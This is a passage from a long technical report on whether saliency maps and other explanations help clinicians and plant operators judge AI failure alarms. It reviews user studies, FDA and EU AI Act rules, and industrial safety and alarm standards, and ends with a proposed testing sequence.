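Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five practicing anesthesiologists. In 198 tasks, the doctors estimated, before surgery began, the risk of hypoxemia. In 523 others, they estimated the risk for the next five minutes. Three doctors had Prescience's help with one half of the tasks, and two had it with the other half, so nobody judged the same case twice. The scores below measure how well the estimates ranked the cases by risk, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

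| | Before surgery | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anesthesiologists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

When doctors had help, they always saw the risk estimate together with its explanation, so the estimate alone could account for the whole improvement. The bottom row makes this more likely. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the doctors moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more often wrong than right. If the explanations had helped them recognize its mistakes, their changes should have improved on it. The explanations may still have persuaded them to stay closer to a good estimate than they otherwise would have, but testing that would require a group that saw only the estimate.

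The test also left out the hardest cases. In the five-minute tasks, patients counted as having hypoxemia if their oxygen level had been at 95% or above for ten minutes and then fell to about 92%. They counted as not having it only if their level stayed at 95% or above for ten minutes before and after. A patient who dipped to 93% and recovered, the kind who sets off false alarms, was in neither group. The preprint estimates that Prescience could help American anesthesiologists anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year, but this assumes that they now foresee 15% of episodes and would foresee 30% with its help. Lundberg and colleagues say trials during live operations are still needed.

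They also trained a second model to imitate the doctors' unaided estimates. Recent oxygen readings counted for less in this model than in Prescience. A doctor who keeps seeing the oxygen trend at the top of the explanation might learn to give it more weight, even when the monitor is off. The experiment did not test for this.

A study of 35 neurosurgeons compared an AI's prediction with and without a saliency map, which the Prescience experiment did not do. According to the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with the prediction, and then with both the prediction and the map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map added. The gain from adding the map was small enough to be chance, and practice could also have contributed because the map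 came last.

### The same score with and without a map

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomized experiments in which only the map differed between groups. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. All saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. One group also saw a heatmap of where the AI had located a possible defect. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

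| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defects or lesions that people found and the share of sound products or healthy lungs that they passed. The published figures imply that the factory AI wrongly rejected about 1.7% of sound products, while workers with the map wrongly rejected only 0.4%, so they must have overruled most of the AI's false alarms. This is the best evidence so far that a map can help people reject a false alarm. Both groups took about five seconds per picture, so the map didn't slow workers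 down.

The radiologists, by contrast, improved only on healthy X-rays. Both groups found the same share of lesions, but radiologists with only the score called about 32% of healthy X-rays diseased, compared with 23% for those who also had the map. The AI made this mistake on about 7%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from radiologists accepting a correct all-clear that they would otherwise have overruled. The equivalent for a failure monitor would be an operator trusting it when it raises no alarm, which is when the operator usually has no map.

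Radiologists with the map also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interpret this as a sign that explanations may promote overreliance, where people accept an output even when it is wrong. The evidence is weak because the published percentages are consistent with an AI that was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays, so a couple of unusual images could have produced the difference. The percentages are also consistent with five wrong predictions among the 200 factory pictures, which is a reason for caution about the workers' 96.9% too.

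The two tasks differ in how easily a person can check the map. A factory worker can compare the marked spot with the reference picture and see whether a component is missing. A shadow on a lung is harder to judge, and a pump's failure is harder still because it hasn't happened yet. An engineer can confirm that the highlighted pressure is falling but can't tell from the reading whether the pump will break down tonight. The factory result probably applies best to alarms with a visible cause, such as a slipped cuff or a disconnected sensor.

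We can see how much this matters by applying the rates from both experiments to the 16 true and 49 false alarms in the worked example, counting each true alarm as a correct prediction and each false alarm as a wrong one.

| Rates from | Map shown | True alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Share of responses to true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | No | 15.0 | 6.7 | 69% |
| Workers | Yes | 15.8 | 1.5 | 91% |
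| Radiologists | No | 11.6 | 20.7 | 36% |
| Radiologists | Yes | 13.1 | 24.1 | 35% |

At the workers' rates, the map would prevent about three-quarters of the unnecessary responses. At the radiologists' rates, the operator would respond to 1.5 more true alarms and 3.4 more false ones, without getting any better at telling them apart. Real operators would probably do worse than the workers' rates suggest. The AI in these experiments was right about at least 90% of the images, so anyone who agreed with it more often was likely to improve. But when three out of four alarms are false, agreeing more often mostly produces unnecessary responses.

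### Explanations for deliberately biased models

Deliberately giving people a faulty model is a harder test of whether explanations help them notice errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran such a trial, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023 and summarized in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

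Each clinician was asked to judge two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. About half, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the models' predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

| | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
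| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful effect is still possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

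According to Jabbour, the problem is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model. Many participants may not have known what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% were unaware that a model could be systematically biased. The researchers suggest that training might help, or that descriptions in words might work better than pictures. The clinicians also saw only three cases from the biased model. A nurse who sees the same strange explanation on dozens of false alarms has a better chance of noticing the pattern, if she later learns which alarms were false.

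### Judging the patient or judging the monitor

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps for images affect what people do. Some found benefits, many found no effect, and some found that people did worse. The method used to compute the map made surprisingly little difference. Automated measures of how well a map reflects the model usually disagreed with the results of tests on people, so the removal tests described earlier can't replace trials with operators.

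The task mattered more. In some of the studies, people judged the AI, for example by predicting its output or finding its biases, and maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. In other studies, people judged the image with the AI's help, as the radiologists did. Maps helped less often in those studies, and usually only when the AI was right.

If Müller's pattern holds for alarms, a map would help a nurse act when her patient really is getting worse but do little to help her reject false alarms. An engineer reviewing last month's false alarms might get more out of the maps, since he is judging the monitor rather than the patient.

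Müller's review excluded time series, so applying its findings to alarms is a guess. Some of its null results may also come from studies too small to detect a benefit, because the review set no minimum standard for sample size or statistical testing.

### HILAD and the correction of a monitor

One of the few experiments with maps of time series supports this second use. Deng, Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Reliable Framework for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, built HILAD, a tool for finding and correcting a network's faults. They tested it on sensor data from a Mars rover and on a simulation of a leaking valve in a space station's carbon dioxide removal system. The networks detected anomalies in recorded data but did not predict future ones.

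HILAD computes a class activation map for every recording and groups recordings that have both similar readings and similar maps. The distance between recordings Q and P is

$$m_{QP} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{readings}}(Q,P) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{maps}}(Q,P),$$

where the first term stretches the readings in time to line them up before comparing them. A person looks at a summary of each group and marks the group as spurious if the network calls the recordings anomalous because of a normal stretch. The software then estimates which other groups have the same fault. It adds random noise to the misleading stretches, so that the network can no longer rely on them, and retrains the network.

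Fifteen graduate students used HILAD, with the network retrained once per trial. On the rover data, the corrected network beat all the alternatives on every classification measure, including precision (positive predictive value). On the simulated data, it had better precision but did not find significantly more anomalies than the other retrained networks. Operators of such a network would get fewer false alarms without having to read the maps themselves.

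The most informative comparison used the same recordings but added the noise at random times instead of at the times the maps highlighted. When the students could mark only whole groups, their network did not clearly beat this alternative on most measures. It had a clear advantage when they could also correct individual recordings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from carefully inspecting single cases, which takes time and requires recordings with anomalies already labeled.

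None of the experiments described here took place in a control room. The factory workers and radiologists needed only five to eleven seconds per image, but they looked at one image at a time, with the heatmap on the object. A control-room operator may have several alarms at once, from machines she can't see, and a map of 120 readings for each. She may also have to phone someone to check whether a sensor is loose. We can't tell from the workers' results whether she would use the maps at all under these conditions.

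### What clinicians say about explained alerts

Interviews can at least show how people expect to use explanations. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each participant saw two patients' records, with the three main factors behind each prediction according to two explanation methods.

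For one patient, one method gave the top rank to the vital sign that triggered the alert, and the other did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign but ranked it differently. These conflicts did not bother the clinicians much as long as the alerts were accurate. Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great".

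That is sensible when the monitor is usually right. But a nurse who responds to every alarm, however odd its explanation, can't use the maps to avoid responding to false alarms. The maps could only help her decide what to check first.

The participants saw only correct predictions, so the study didn't test false alarms. Conflicting explanations might matter much more if the clinicians had to decide whether to believe the alert. Rahman and colleagues call for research on predictions that are plausible but conflict with a clinician's own reasoning.

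Twelve of the 14 said in some form that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. This makes a plausible map persuasive even when the alarm is false. One junior doctor feared that such tools would become bargaining chips when a team disagrees, because colleagues trust data on a screen more than someone's intuition. One person's overreliance on an alarm could then leave the whole team feeling unable to contradict it.

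Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure, and showed them three explanations of a single prediction. Most preferred a SHAP chart because they found it easy to read. They also valued counterfactual explanations as a guide to action. These describe what would have to be different for the prediction to change. Because participants saw only one prediction, the study measured their preferences but could not test whether the explanations help them tell true alarms from false ones. Even this much user feedback is unusual, since in a review of 213 cardiac studies that Haas and colleagues cite, almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% asked health professionals for feedback.

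Surveys of trust are easier to run, and researchers often overinterpret them. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, developed a system that classifies heartbeats and uses a language model to turn SHAP values into short written reports. They showed sample reports to 12 cardiologists. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Khalid and colleagues present these responses as strong validation of their approach, although in a note to the results they describe the survey as formative and not as clinical validation.

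The cardiologists rated statements but made no diagnoses, so the survey couldn't measure whether the reports improved their decisions. People can trust a monitor more without judging its alarms any better. Suppose explanations lead a nurse to respond to 90% of both true and false alarms instead of 70%. In the worked example, she would respond to about 14 true alarms instead of 11, and to 44 false alarms instead of 34. She would catch three more failures and could report that she trusts the monitor more, but a rule to respond to more alarms would have had the same effect without any explanations.

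Researchers can test whether people respond to the content of an explanation by showing them a wrong one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test in ten cases. The software shuffled the contributions among the patient's measurements, and the clinicians did not know the explanations were wrong. If a nurse is as confident with a shuffled map as with the correct one, her trust comes from having an explanation at all rather than from what it shows.

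## What do regulators and safety standards require of an explained alarm?

None of the main American, European or industrial rules explicitly requires a manufacturer that displays a saliency map with its alarms to prove that the map reflects what the monitor used. Most don't require an explanation at all, and those that come closest require only that the operator can interpret the output.

### When American law exempts decision-support software

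The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some of this software. The FDA's current interpretation of that exemption is in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance dated January 29, 2026. It replaced a version from January 6, and the FDA still listed it as final in early September.

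Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system of sensors.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a single potassium result or a treatment guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing her judgment.
- It lets her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

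The condition on signals rules out most failure monitors. The FDA interprets "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. A single blood pressure result is medical information, while the readings of a continuous glucose sensor are a pattern. The Hypotension Prediction Index analyzes a pressure wave, so it clearly fails. The case of P-WIN is less clear because it draws data from the patient's record every 30 minutes, and the agency recognizes a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. But the record of a child in intensive care contains repeated vital signs, so P-WIN would probably fail too.

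According to the guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision also does not meet the independent-review condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. The index gives an average warning of about two and a half minutes, which leaves little time for such a review.

The guidance illustrates this with pairs of similar programs. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program as a device if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It would also regulate software that predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements and is meant to prompt an immediate escalation of care.

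MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gives a risk score or probability of a condition as a device. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes the January revision as easing enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. The change has little effect on urgent alarms based on streaming data.

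### Can a map change a monitor's status?

Adding a saliency map can't exempt a monitor that analyzes streaming vital signs, because the monitor still analyzes a pattern. It can't exempt an urgent alarm either, because it doesn't give the clinician more time. Selling the map as a separate program probably wouldn't help, because that program would have to analyze the same readings to compute the map.

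A map could be useful for slower software that uses a few separate measurements. Suppose a program estimates a clinic patient's one-year risk of heart failure from her age, smoking history and one blood pressure reading. A list of SHAP values could help her doctor review the estimate, but it would not be enough alone. To let doctors review such estimates independently, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built the algorithm, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient and flagging missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

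The guidance doesn't recommend a particular attribution method or set a test of faithfulness. Developers may make independent review possible in other ways, so a program could meet the condition without a saliency map, for example by applying a published guideline and showing which of its rules the patient met.

A tool's legal status also doesn't reliably show whether hospitals use it. According to the same MedTech Dive report, hospitals were already using sepsis-detection software that the FDA had not reviewed when the agency authorized its first AI tool for predicting sepsis in 2024.

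### The evidence behind Sepsis ImmunoScore

That first tool was Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis. It combines up to 22 measurements into a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories, and displays SHAP values with the result. A clinician orders it once, like a laboratory test, for a patient with suspected sepsis, so it is not a continuous monitor. But the FDA (2024), in its order of April 2, 2024, created a device category that also covers sepsis software with alarms, so the order shows what a maker of such an alarm would have to prove.

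The order requires clinical tests on representative patients, with measures such as sensitivity or positive predictive value. It also requires tests of how the outputs respond to measurement errors and missing inputs, a study of whether users interpret the results correctly, and a plan for checking performance after the sale. The screen must include the information necessary to interpret the output, but the order doesn't mention SHAP or any other attribution method, so a competitor could meet these requirements without a saliency map.

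Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the clinical evidence. Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients and validated it on 746 others from three hospitals. The model's ranking score was 0.81, against a goal of at least 0.75. The summary describes the validation hospitals as independent of both training and tuning, but its tables show that two of them, which accounted for half of the validation patients, had supplied patients for tuning.

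Of the 151 patients with sepsis within 24 hours, 99 had already developed it when the score was ready and 52 developed it afterwards. A failure monitor has to detect the later cases, and the categories were less informative for them.

| Risk category | Sepsis within 24 hours, all patients | Sepsis after the result, excluding those who already had it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Medium | 12.7% | 5.5% |
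| High | 36.6% | 14.2% |
| Very high | 69.7% | 50.0% |

The summary also warns that the score is not a probability. A score of 50, for example, corresponds to a risk of sepsis below 50%. The SHAP values divide up this uncalibrated score, so a nurse can't read them as percentage points of risk.

### Was the explanation tested?

Prenosis did test the SHAP values, but mainly for stability. According to Innolitics' copy of the summary, the company made 200 altered versions of each patient's data by adding random errors within accepted measurement tolerances. It then measured how similar the SHAP values remained, using the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, this is

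$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between patients}}{\text{variance between patients} + \text{variance from measurement error}}.$$

An ICC of 0.90 means that measurement error causes a tenth of the total variation in a reading's SHAP value. The target ICC was above 0.90 for the ten most important inputs and above 0.75 for the others, with none below 0.50. All inputs met their target except temperature, whose ICC was between 0.50 and 0.75. The summary attributes this to the large error the test allowed for temperature, 1°C, which is enough to make a patient with a normal temperature look feverish.

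The summary concludes that the values are "adequately reproducible and correct", but the test supports only reproducibility. A fake explanation could score each reading by its distance from the average patient's, without using the model. Its scores would be about as stable as the readings themselves, so it could easily pass the test. The section on SHAP describes no removal test or planted-signal test that would expose such a fake.

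Stability under measurement error is still worth testing, because an explanation that changes with every small error would be useless at the bedside. But the software estimates the SHAP values by random sampling with a fixed seed, so identical data always give identical values, even if a different seed would have given a different ranking. If the test used the same seed throughout, it could not show how much the explanation depends on the seed.

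The user study involved 15 nurses, five physicians, five physician assistants and five nurse practitioners. After training, they viewed an image of the result screen by videoconference and answered questions about it, including whether they understood the SHAP values and found them useful. All 30 scored above the 90% pass mark, but the listed tasks didn't include recognizing a wrong score. The summary lists overreliance as a risk and cites the user study, the labeling and the on-screen information as ways to reduce it. None of them measures whether people follow wrong scores less often when they see the explanation.

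*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) describes assessments of how well 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians understood the SHAP values and how useful they thought the values were. Both are worth assessing, but a clinician who understands a SHAP chart perfectly can still accept a false alarm.

The display is easy to misread. It lists measurements under "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis" and "Parameters Decreasing Risk of Sepsis", but the summary states that the SHAP values explain only how the algorithm calculated the score and do not indicate how much importance a clinician should give a measurement. A heading such as "Measurements that raised this score" would be more accurate.

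### What the European AI Act requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires developers to make systems that the Act classes as high-risk transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. If a high-risk monitor can produce a saliency map, the developer must describe that ability, but Article 13 doesn't require every monitor to produce one.

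Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid but doesn't specify a method or a test of faithfulness.

These duties do give a regulator a reason to ask for such a test. If a developer offers a map to help nurses interpret an alarm correctly, a map that highlights readings the monitor ignored would defeat that purpose. Effective oversight would also require evidence on whether the map helps nurses, since explanations did not clearly help clinicians in the trial with deliberately biased models.

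Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could meet this duty without a score for each reading. A saliency map alone would not be enough, because it doesn't show what the staff decided or why.

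Few failure alarms fall under the right to an explanation in Article 86. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, so a patient might be able to use this right if such a system delayed their treatment. An ordinary ward monitor is more likely to be high-risk because it is a medical device, and those come under Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover. Article 86 also exempts critical infrastructure systems, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. Articles 13 and 14 still apply to these components, so their operators should get the information they need.

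### The new European dates

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 through an amendment called the AI Omnibus. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the EU published it on July 24 and it entered into force on July 27. The Act's general application date of August 2, 2026 did not change, but the two groups of high-risk systems have later dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

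| Duties apply from | Legal basis | Systems covered | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Article 6(2) and Annex III | Stand-alone systems in listed fields, including critical infrastructure | Monitor that serves as a safety component in a city's water supply |
| August 2, 2028 | Article 6(1) and Annex I, Section A | Systems in products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices | Ward monitor that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device |

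National Law Review lists machinery with medical devices in the group with the 2028 date, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats machinery as a special case. Machine builders should therefore check the amended text before planning around that date.

Article 111(2) of the Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use from these duties unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore run an older monitor for years after 2028 without the information that Article 13 requires for new ones.

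A monitor that only helps a factory schedule maintenance may not be high-risk, but calling it advisory doesn't settle the question. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's reading of new European Commission guidance, a system that is a regulated product or a safety component of one can be high-risk because of the ways it could realistically fail, as well as its stated purpose. If a press could injure someone when its monitor fails to stop it, labeling the monitor "for information only" gives the manufacturer little protection.

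### Advisory monitors and safety functions

Industrial safety standards similarly distinguish advisory monitors from monitors credited with reducing risk, which engineers' safety calculations depend on. An advisory monitor may save money or prevent damage, but the plant is safe enough without it.

Suppose pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, and the plant tolerates one accident in a thousand years. If a relief valve fails 1% of the time it is needed, the accident rate is

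$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ per year},$$

which meets the target. Any monitor added to this vessel is advisory. If the valve fails 10% of the time, the plant needs another protection. Suppose engineers use a monitor that catches 80% of the pressure rises, and an operator who acts in time on 90% of its true alarms. Together they stop 72% of the rises and fail on 28%, so the rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.10 \times 0.28 = 0.0028 \text{ per year}.$$

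This is nearly three times the target. Even a map that led the operator to act on every true alarm would lower the rate only to 0.002, because the monitor would miss a fifth of the pressure rises.

An advisory monitor can become a safety function without anyone deciding that it should. If a plant inspects its pumps less often because the monitor has raised no alarms, the plant's safety depends on the monitor detecting failures. Engineers can check for this by asking whether they would change inspections, staffing or operating limits if the monitor were off for a month.

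### IEC 61508 and its gap for trained models

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It requires engineers to analyze the hazards, specify what each safety function must do and how reliably, and document the evidence from design to operation. The reliability targets come in four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table below shows the limits for a function needed no more than once a year. The last column shows how many real failures in a row a monitor would have to catch to demonstrate with 95% confidence that its miss rate is within the limit.

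| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Failures caught without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

The monitor in the worked example misses 20% of failures, which is too many even for SIL 1, and broken hardware or a slow operator would add to that. A lower miss rate is hard to demonstrate because failures are rare. A plant with two relevant failures a year would need about 15 years to observe 29 failures.

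IEC 61508 normally handles software errors through strict development methods, in which reviewers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. A trained model's decision rule is stored in its weights, so reviewers have no such code to trace. The standard does not require engineers to provide a saliency map instead, and it sets no test of whether a map is faithful. A map could still help engineers find a flaw, such as a monitor that responds to a plant's maintenance schedule instead of its pressure readings, but they would then have to fix the flaw and test the monitor again.

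ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, distinguishes four kinds of AI: AI inside a safety function, AI that engineers use only during development, AI outside the function that could still affect it, and AI isolated so that it can't. Even an advisory monitor on a control-room screen can affect safety if a reassuring output could persuade an operator to override an automatic shutdown. Engineers could prevent this by making the shutdown impossible to override from the control room.

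The report also addresses whether existing safety standards are enough for a given type of AI, whether extra methods could fill the gaps, or whether no suitable methods are known. It discusses transparency and explainability as properties that affect risk. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so it mandates neither an explanation nor proof that the explanation is faithful. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and examples. Engineers should check its status and wording before citing it in a safety case.

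### What an industrial alarm has to justify

ISA-18.2 (2016) and IEC 62682 (second edition, 2022) cover alarms in process plants such as refineries and chemical works. They define an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, the plant must record the expected response and what could happen if the operator does nothing. A forecast that a pump may fail within five hours might not qualify. The plant could instead show it as an alert, which the operator can evaluate when time allows.

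The standards also give benchmarks for alarm rates: an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator is likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. The monitor in the worked example raised an alarm in 65 of 1,000 windows. If it checks ten machines every minute and every flagged window counts as a new alarm, an operator gets about 39 alarms an hour, compared with the benchmark of about six. Attaching saliency maps would not lower that number, though suppressing repeated alarms would.

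Both standards require an explanation, which engineers write in advance, of what the alarm means and what to do about it. This is hard to write for a monitor with 120 sensors, because "pump failure likely" could call for a new seal, a change in water flow or a check for a loose cable. Neither standard requires an explanation of how a model reached its output, or evidence that such an explanation is faithful.

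A map could help by connecting each alarm to a response. The screen could show the procedure for inspecting the seals if seal temperatures rank highest, or for adjusting the flow if flow ranks highest. But the map would then determine what the operator does first. If it highlighted flow when the monitor had reacted to seal temperature, the operator could spend the available time adjusting the wrong part of a pump that was about to fail. A plant that uses maps this way should test them as part of the alarm, even though the standards don't specifically require it.

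## What should be tested before operators rely on the map?

Because the standards set no test for a saliency map, each hospital or plant must decide what evidence it needs before an operator acts on one. Researchers disagree about where that evidence should come from. Some would rely on the monitor's measured performance and keep maps out of individual decisions. Others would replace the monitor with a model simple enough to read, and others would keep the maps to find faults and challenge outputs.

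### Validation or explanation

In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued that current explanations can't justify individual decisions, and that trust should rest on rigorous validation instead. As *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the argument, a user often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so she falls back on intuition. A nurse looking at one map has this problem, but a record of 300 past alarms would show her how often such alarms are right.

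Ghassemi also thinks that explanations can do harm. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when it showed its weighting formula than when it showed nothing. She would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it was trained on patients unlike theirs, and use explanations to audit models for flaws and bias.

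Cinà and colleagues reply that a hospital can have both validation and explanation. Their best argument is that an entry in a patient's record, such as a glucose value, has a clear meaning that a clinician can check, while a highlighted patch of an image doesn't show what the model recognized there. This applies to P-WIN's list of named variables, but less well to a pressure wave or a vibration signal, where one reading means about as little as one pixel. They add that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before paying for a trial.

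Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, object that validation measures average performance and doesn't guarantee that a model works for a particular patient. That is true, but a saliency map doesn't guarantee it either. More usefully, they propose probing an opaque model systematically, for example by checking whether the predicted risk would change if a patient's lactate were lower. They cite networks trained to detect pneumonia that had learned to identify which hospital took the X-ray. Explanations can expose such a fault, but so can testing the model at another hospital.

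Ghassemi accepts explanations for audits, and Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can't replace evaluation. They still disagree about whether an explanation helps with individual decisions. A hospital can test this for its own monitor, but few have done so. In April 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still listed insufficient clinical validation, instability and limited faithfulness among the weaknesses of current methods.

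### A monitor that needs no separate map

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining opaque models at all. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. This argument fits methods such as LIME, which replace the model with a simple formula. It doesn't fit an occlusion score, which correctly measures only how much the model's output changes when part of the input is hidden. But Rudin also objects that a map shows which inputs mattered and not how the model used them, and this still applies to occlusion.

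She recommends models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few meaningful terms. Suppose a ward monitor that sums such terms gives log-odds of 0.5, a risk of 62%, and low cuff pressure added 1.5 to that total. A nurse who finds that the cuff has slipped can subtract the 1.5, which leaves log-odds of −1.0, a risk of 27%. With an opaque monitor, she could only guess at the correction unless the software let her rerun it without the cuff reading.

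Rudin disputes that such models must be less accurate. When data come as meaningful features, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In her work on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results led to larger improvements, because the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. The plain pressure alarm that nearly matched the Hypotension Prediction Index also supports her view.

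Her claim is weaker for raw waves and vibrations, where engineers must first find the right features. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models can't adequately capture many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average. Mangalam and Kiyono imagine two monitors for cardiac arrest, one with five understandable variables and 75% sensitivity, the other with hundreds of variables and 85% sensitivity. At the 2% base rate of the worked example, the opaque monitor would catch two more failures in 1,000 windows. But the choice also depends on specificity. If the opaque monitor's specificity were 93% instead of 95%, it would also raise about 20 more false alarms.

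Even a readable model may need software to explain it. *No silver bullet* argues that people who read off an explanation by hand often include conditions that made no difference. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether a pump is hot and then, on both branches, sounds the alarm if pressure is falling. The path for a hot pump lists heat and falling pressure, although heat is irrelevant. Software can efficiently find the shorter explanation, which is falling pressure alone. Readability doesn't prevent overreliance either. In Ghassemi's example, people missed the transparent model's errors.

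### An order for the tests

A site should test the monitor before the map, because even a perfectly faithful map can't rescue a monitor that doesn't predict failures.

| Test | What failure should stop |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and calibration at the site | The alarm; if only calibration fails, the display of the probability |
| Faithfulness on planted faults | Showing the map to operators |
| Stability under sensor noise | Ranking individual readings on the screen |
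| Stability under retraining | Treating the map as evidence of what causes failures |
| Operators' decisions with and without the map | Showing the map with live alarms |
| Silent running | Switching on whichever part failed, the alarm or the map |
| Live use with continuing checks | Further display of the failing part until the team finds the reason |

Engineers should first run the monitor on recent records from the site, including the difficult windows in which no failure occurred. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, the 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value runs from about 18% to 34%. If the monitor catches 16 of 20 failures, the interval for its sensitivity runs from about 58% to 92%. Engineers should also build an interpretable model from the same data. If its performance is within a previously agreed margin of the monitor's, the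 site can use it instead and skip most of the map tests.

### Planting a fault in real data

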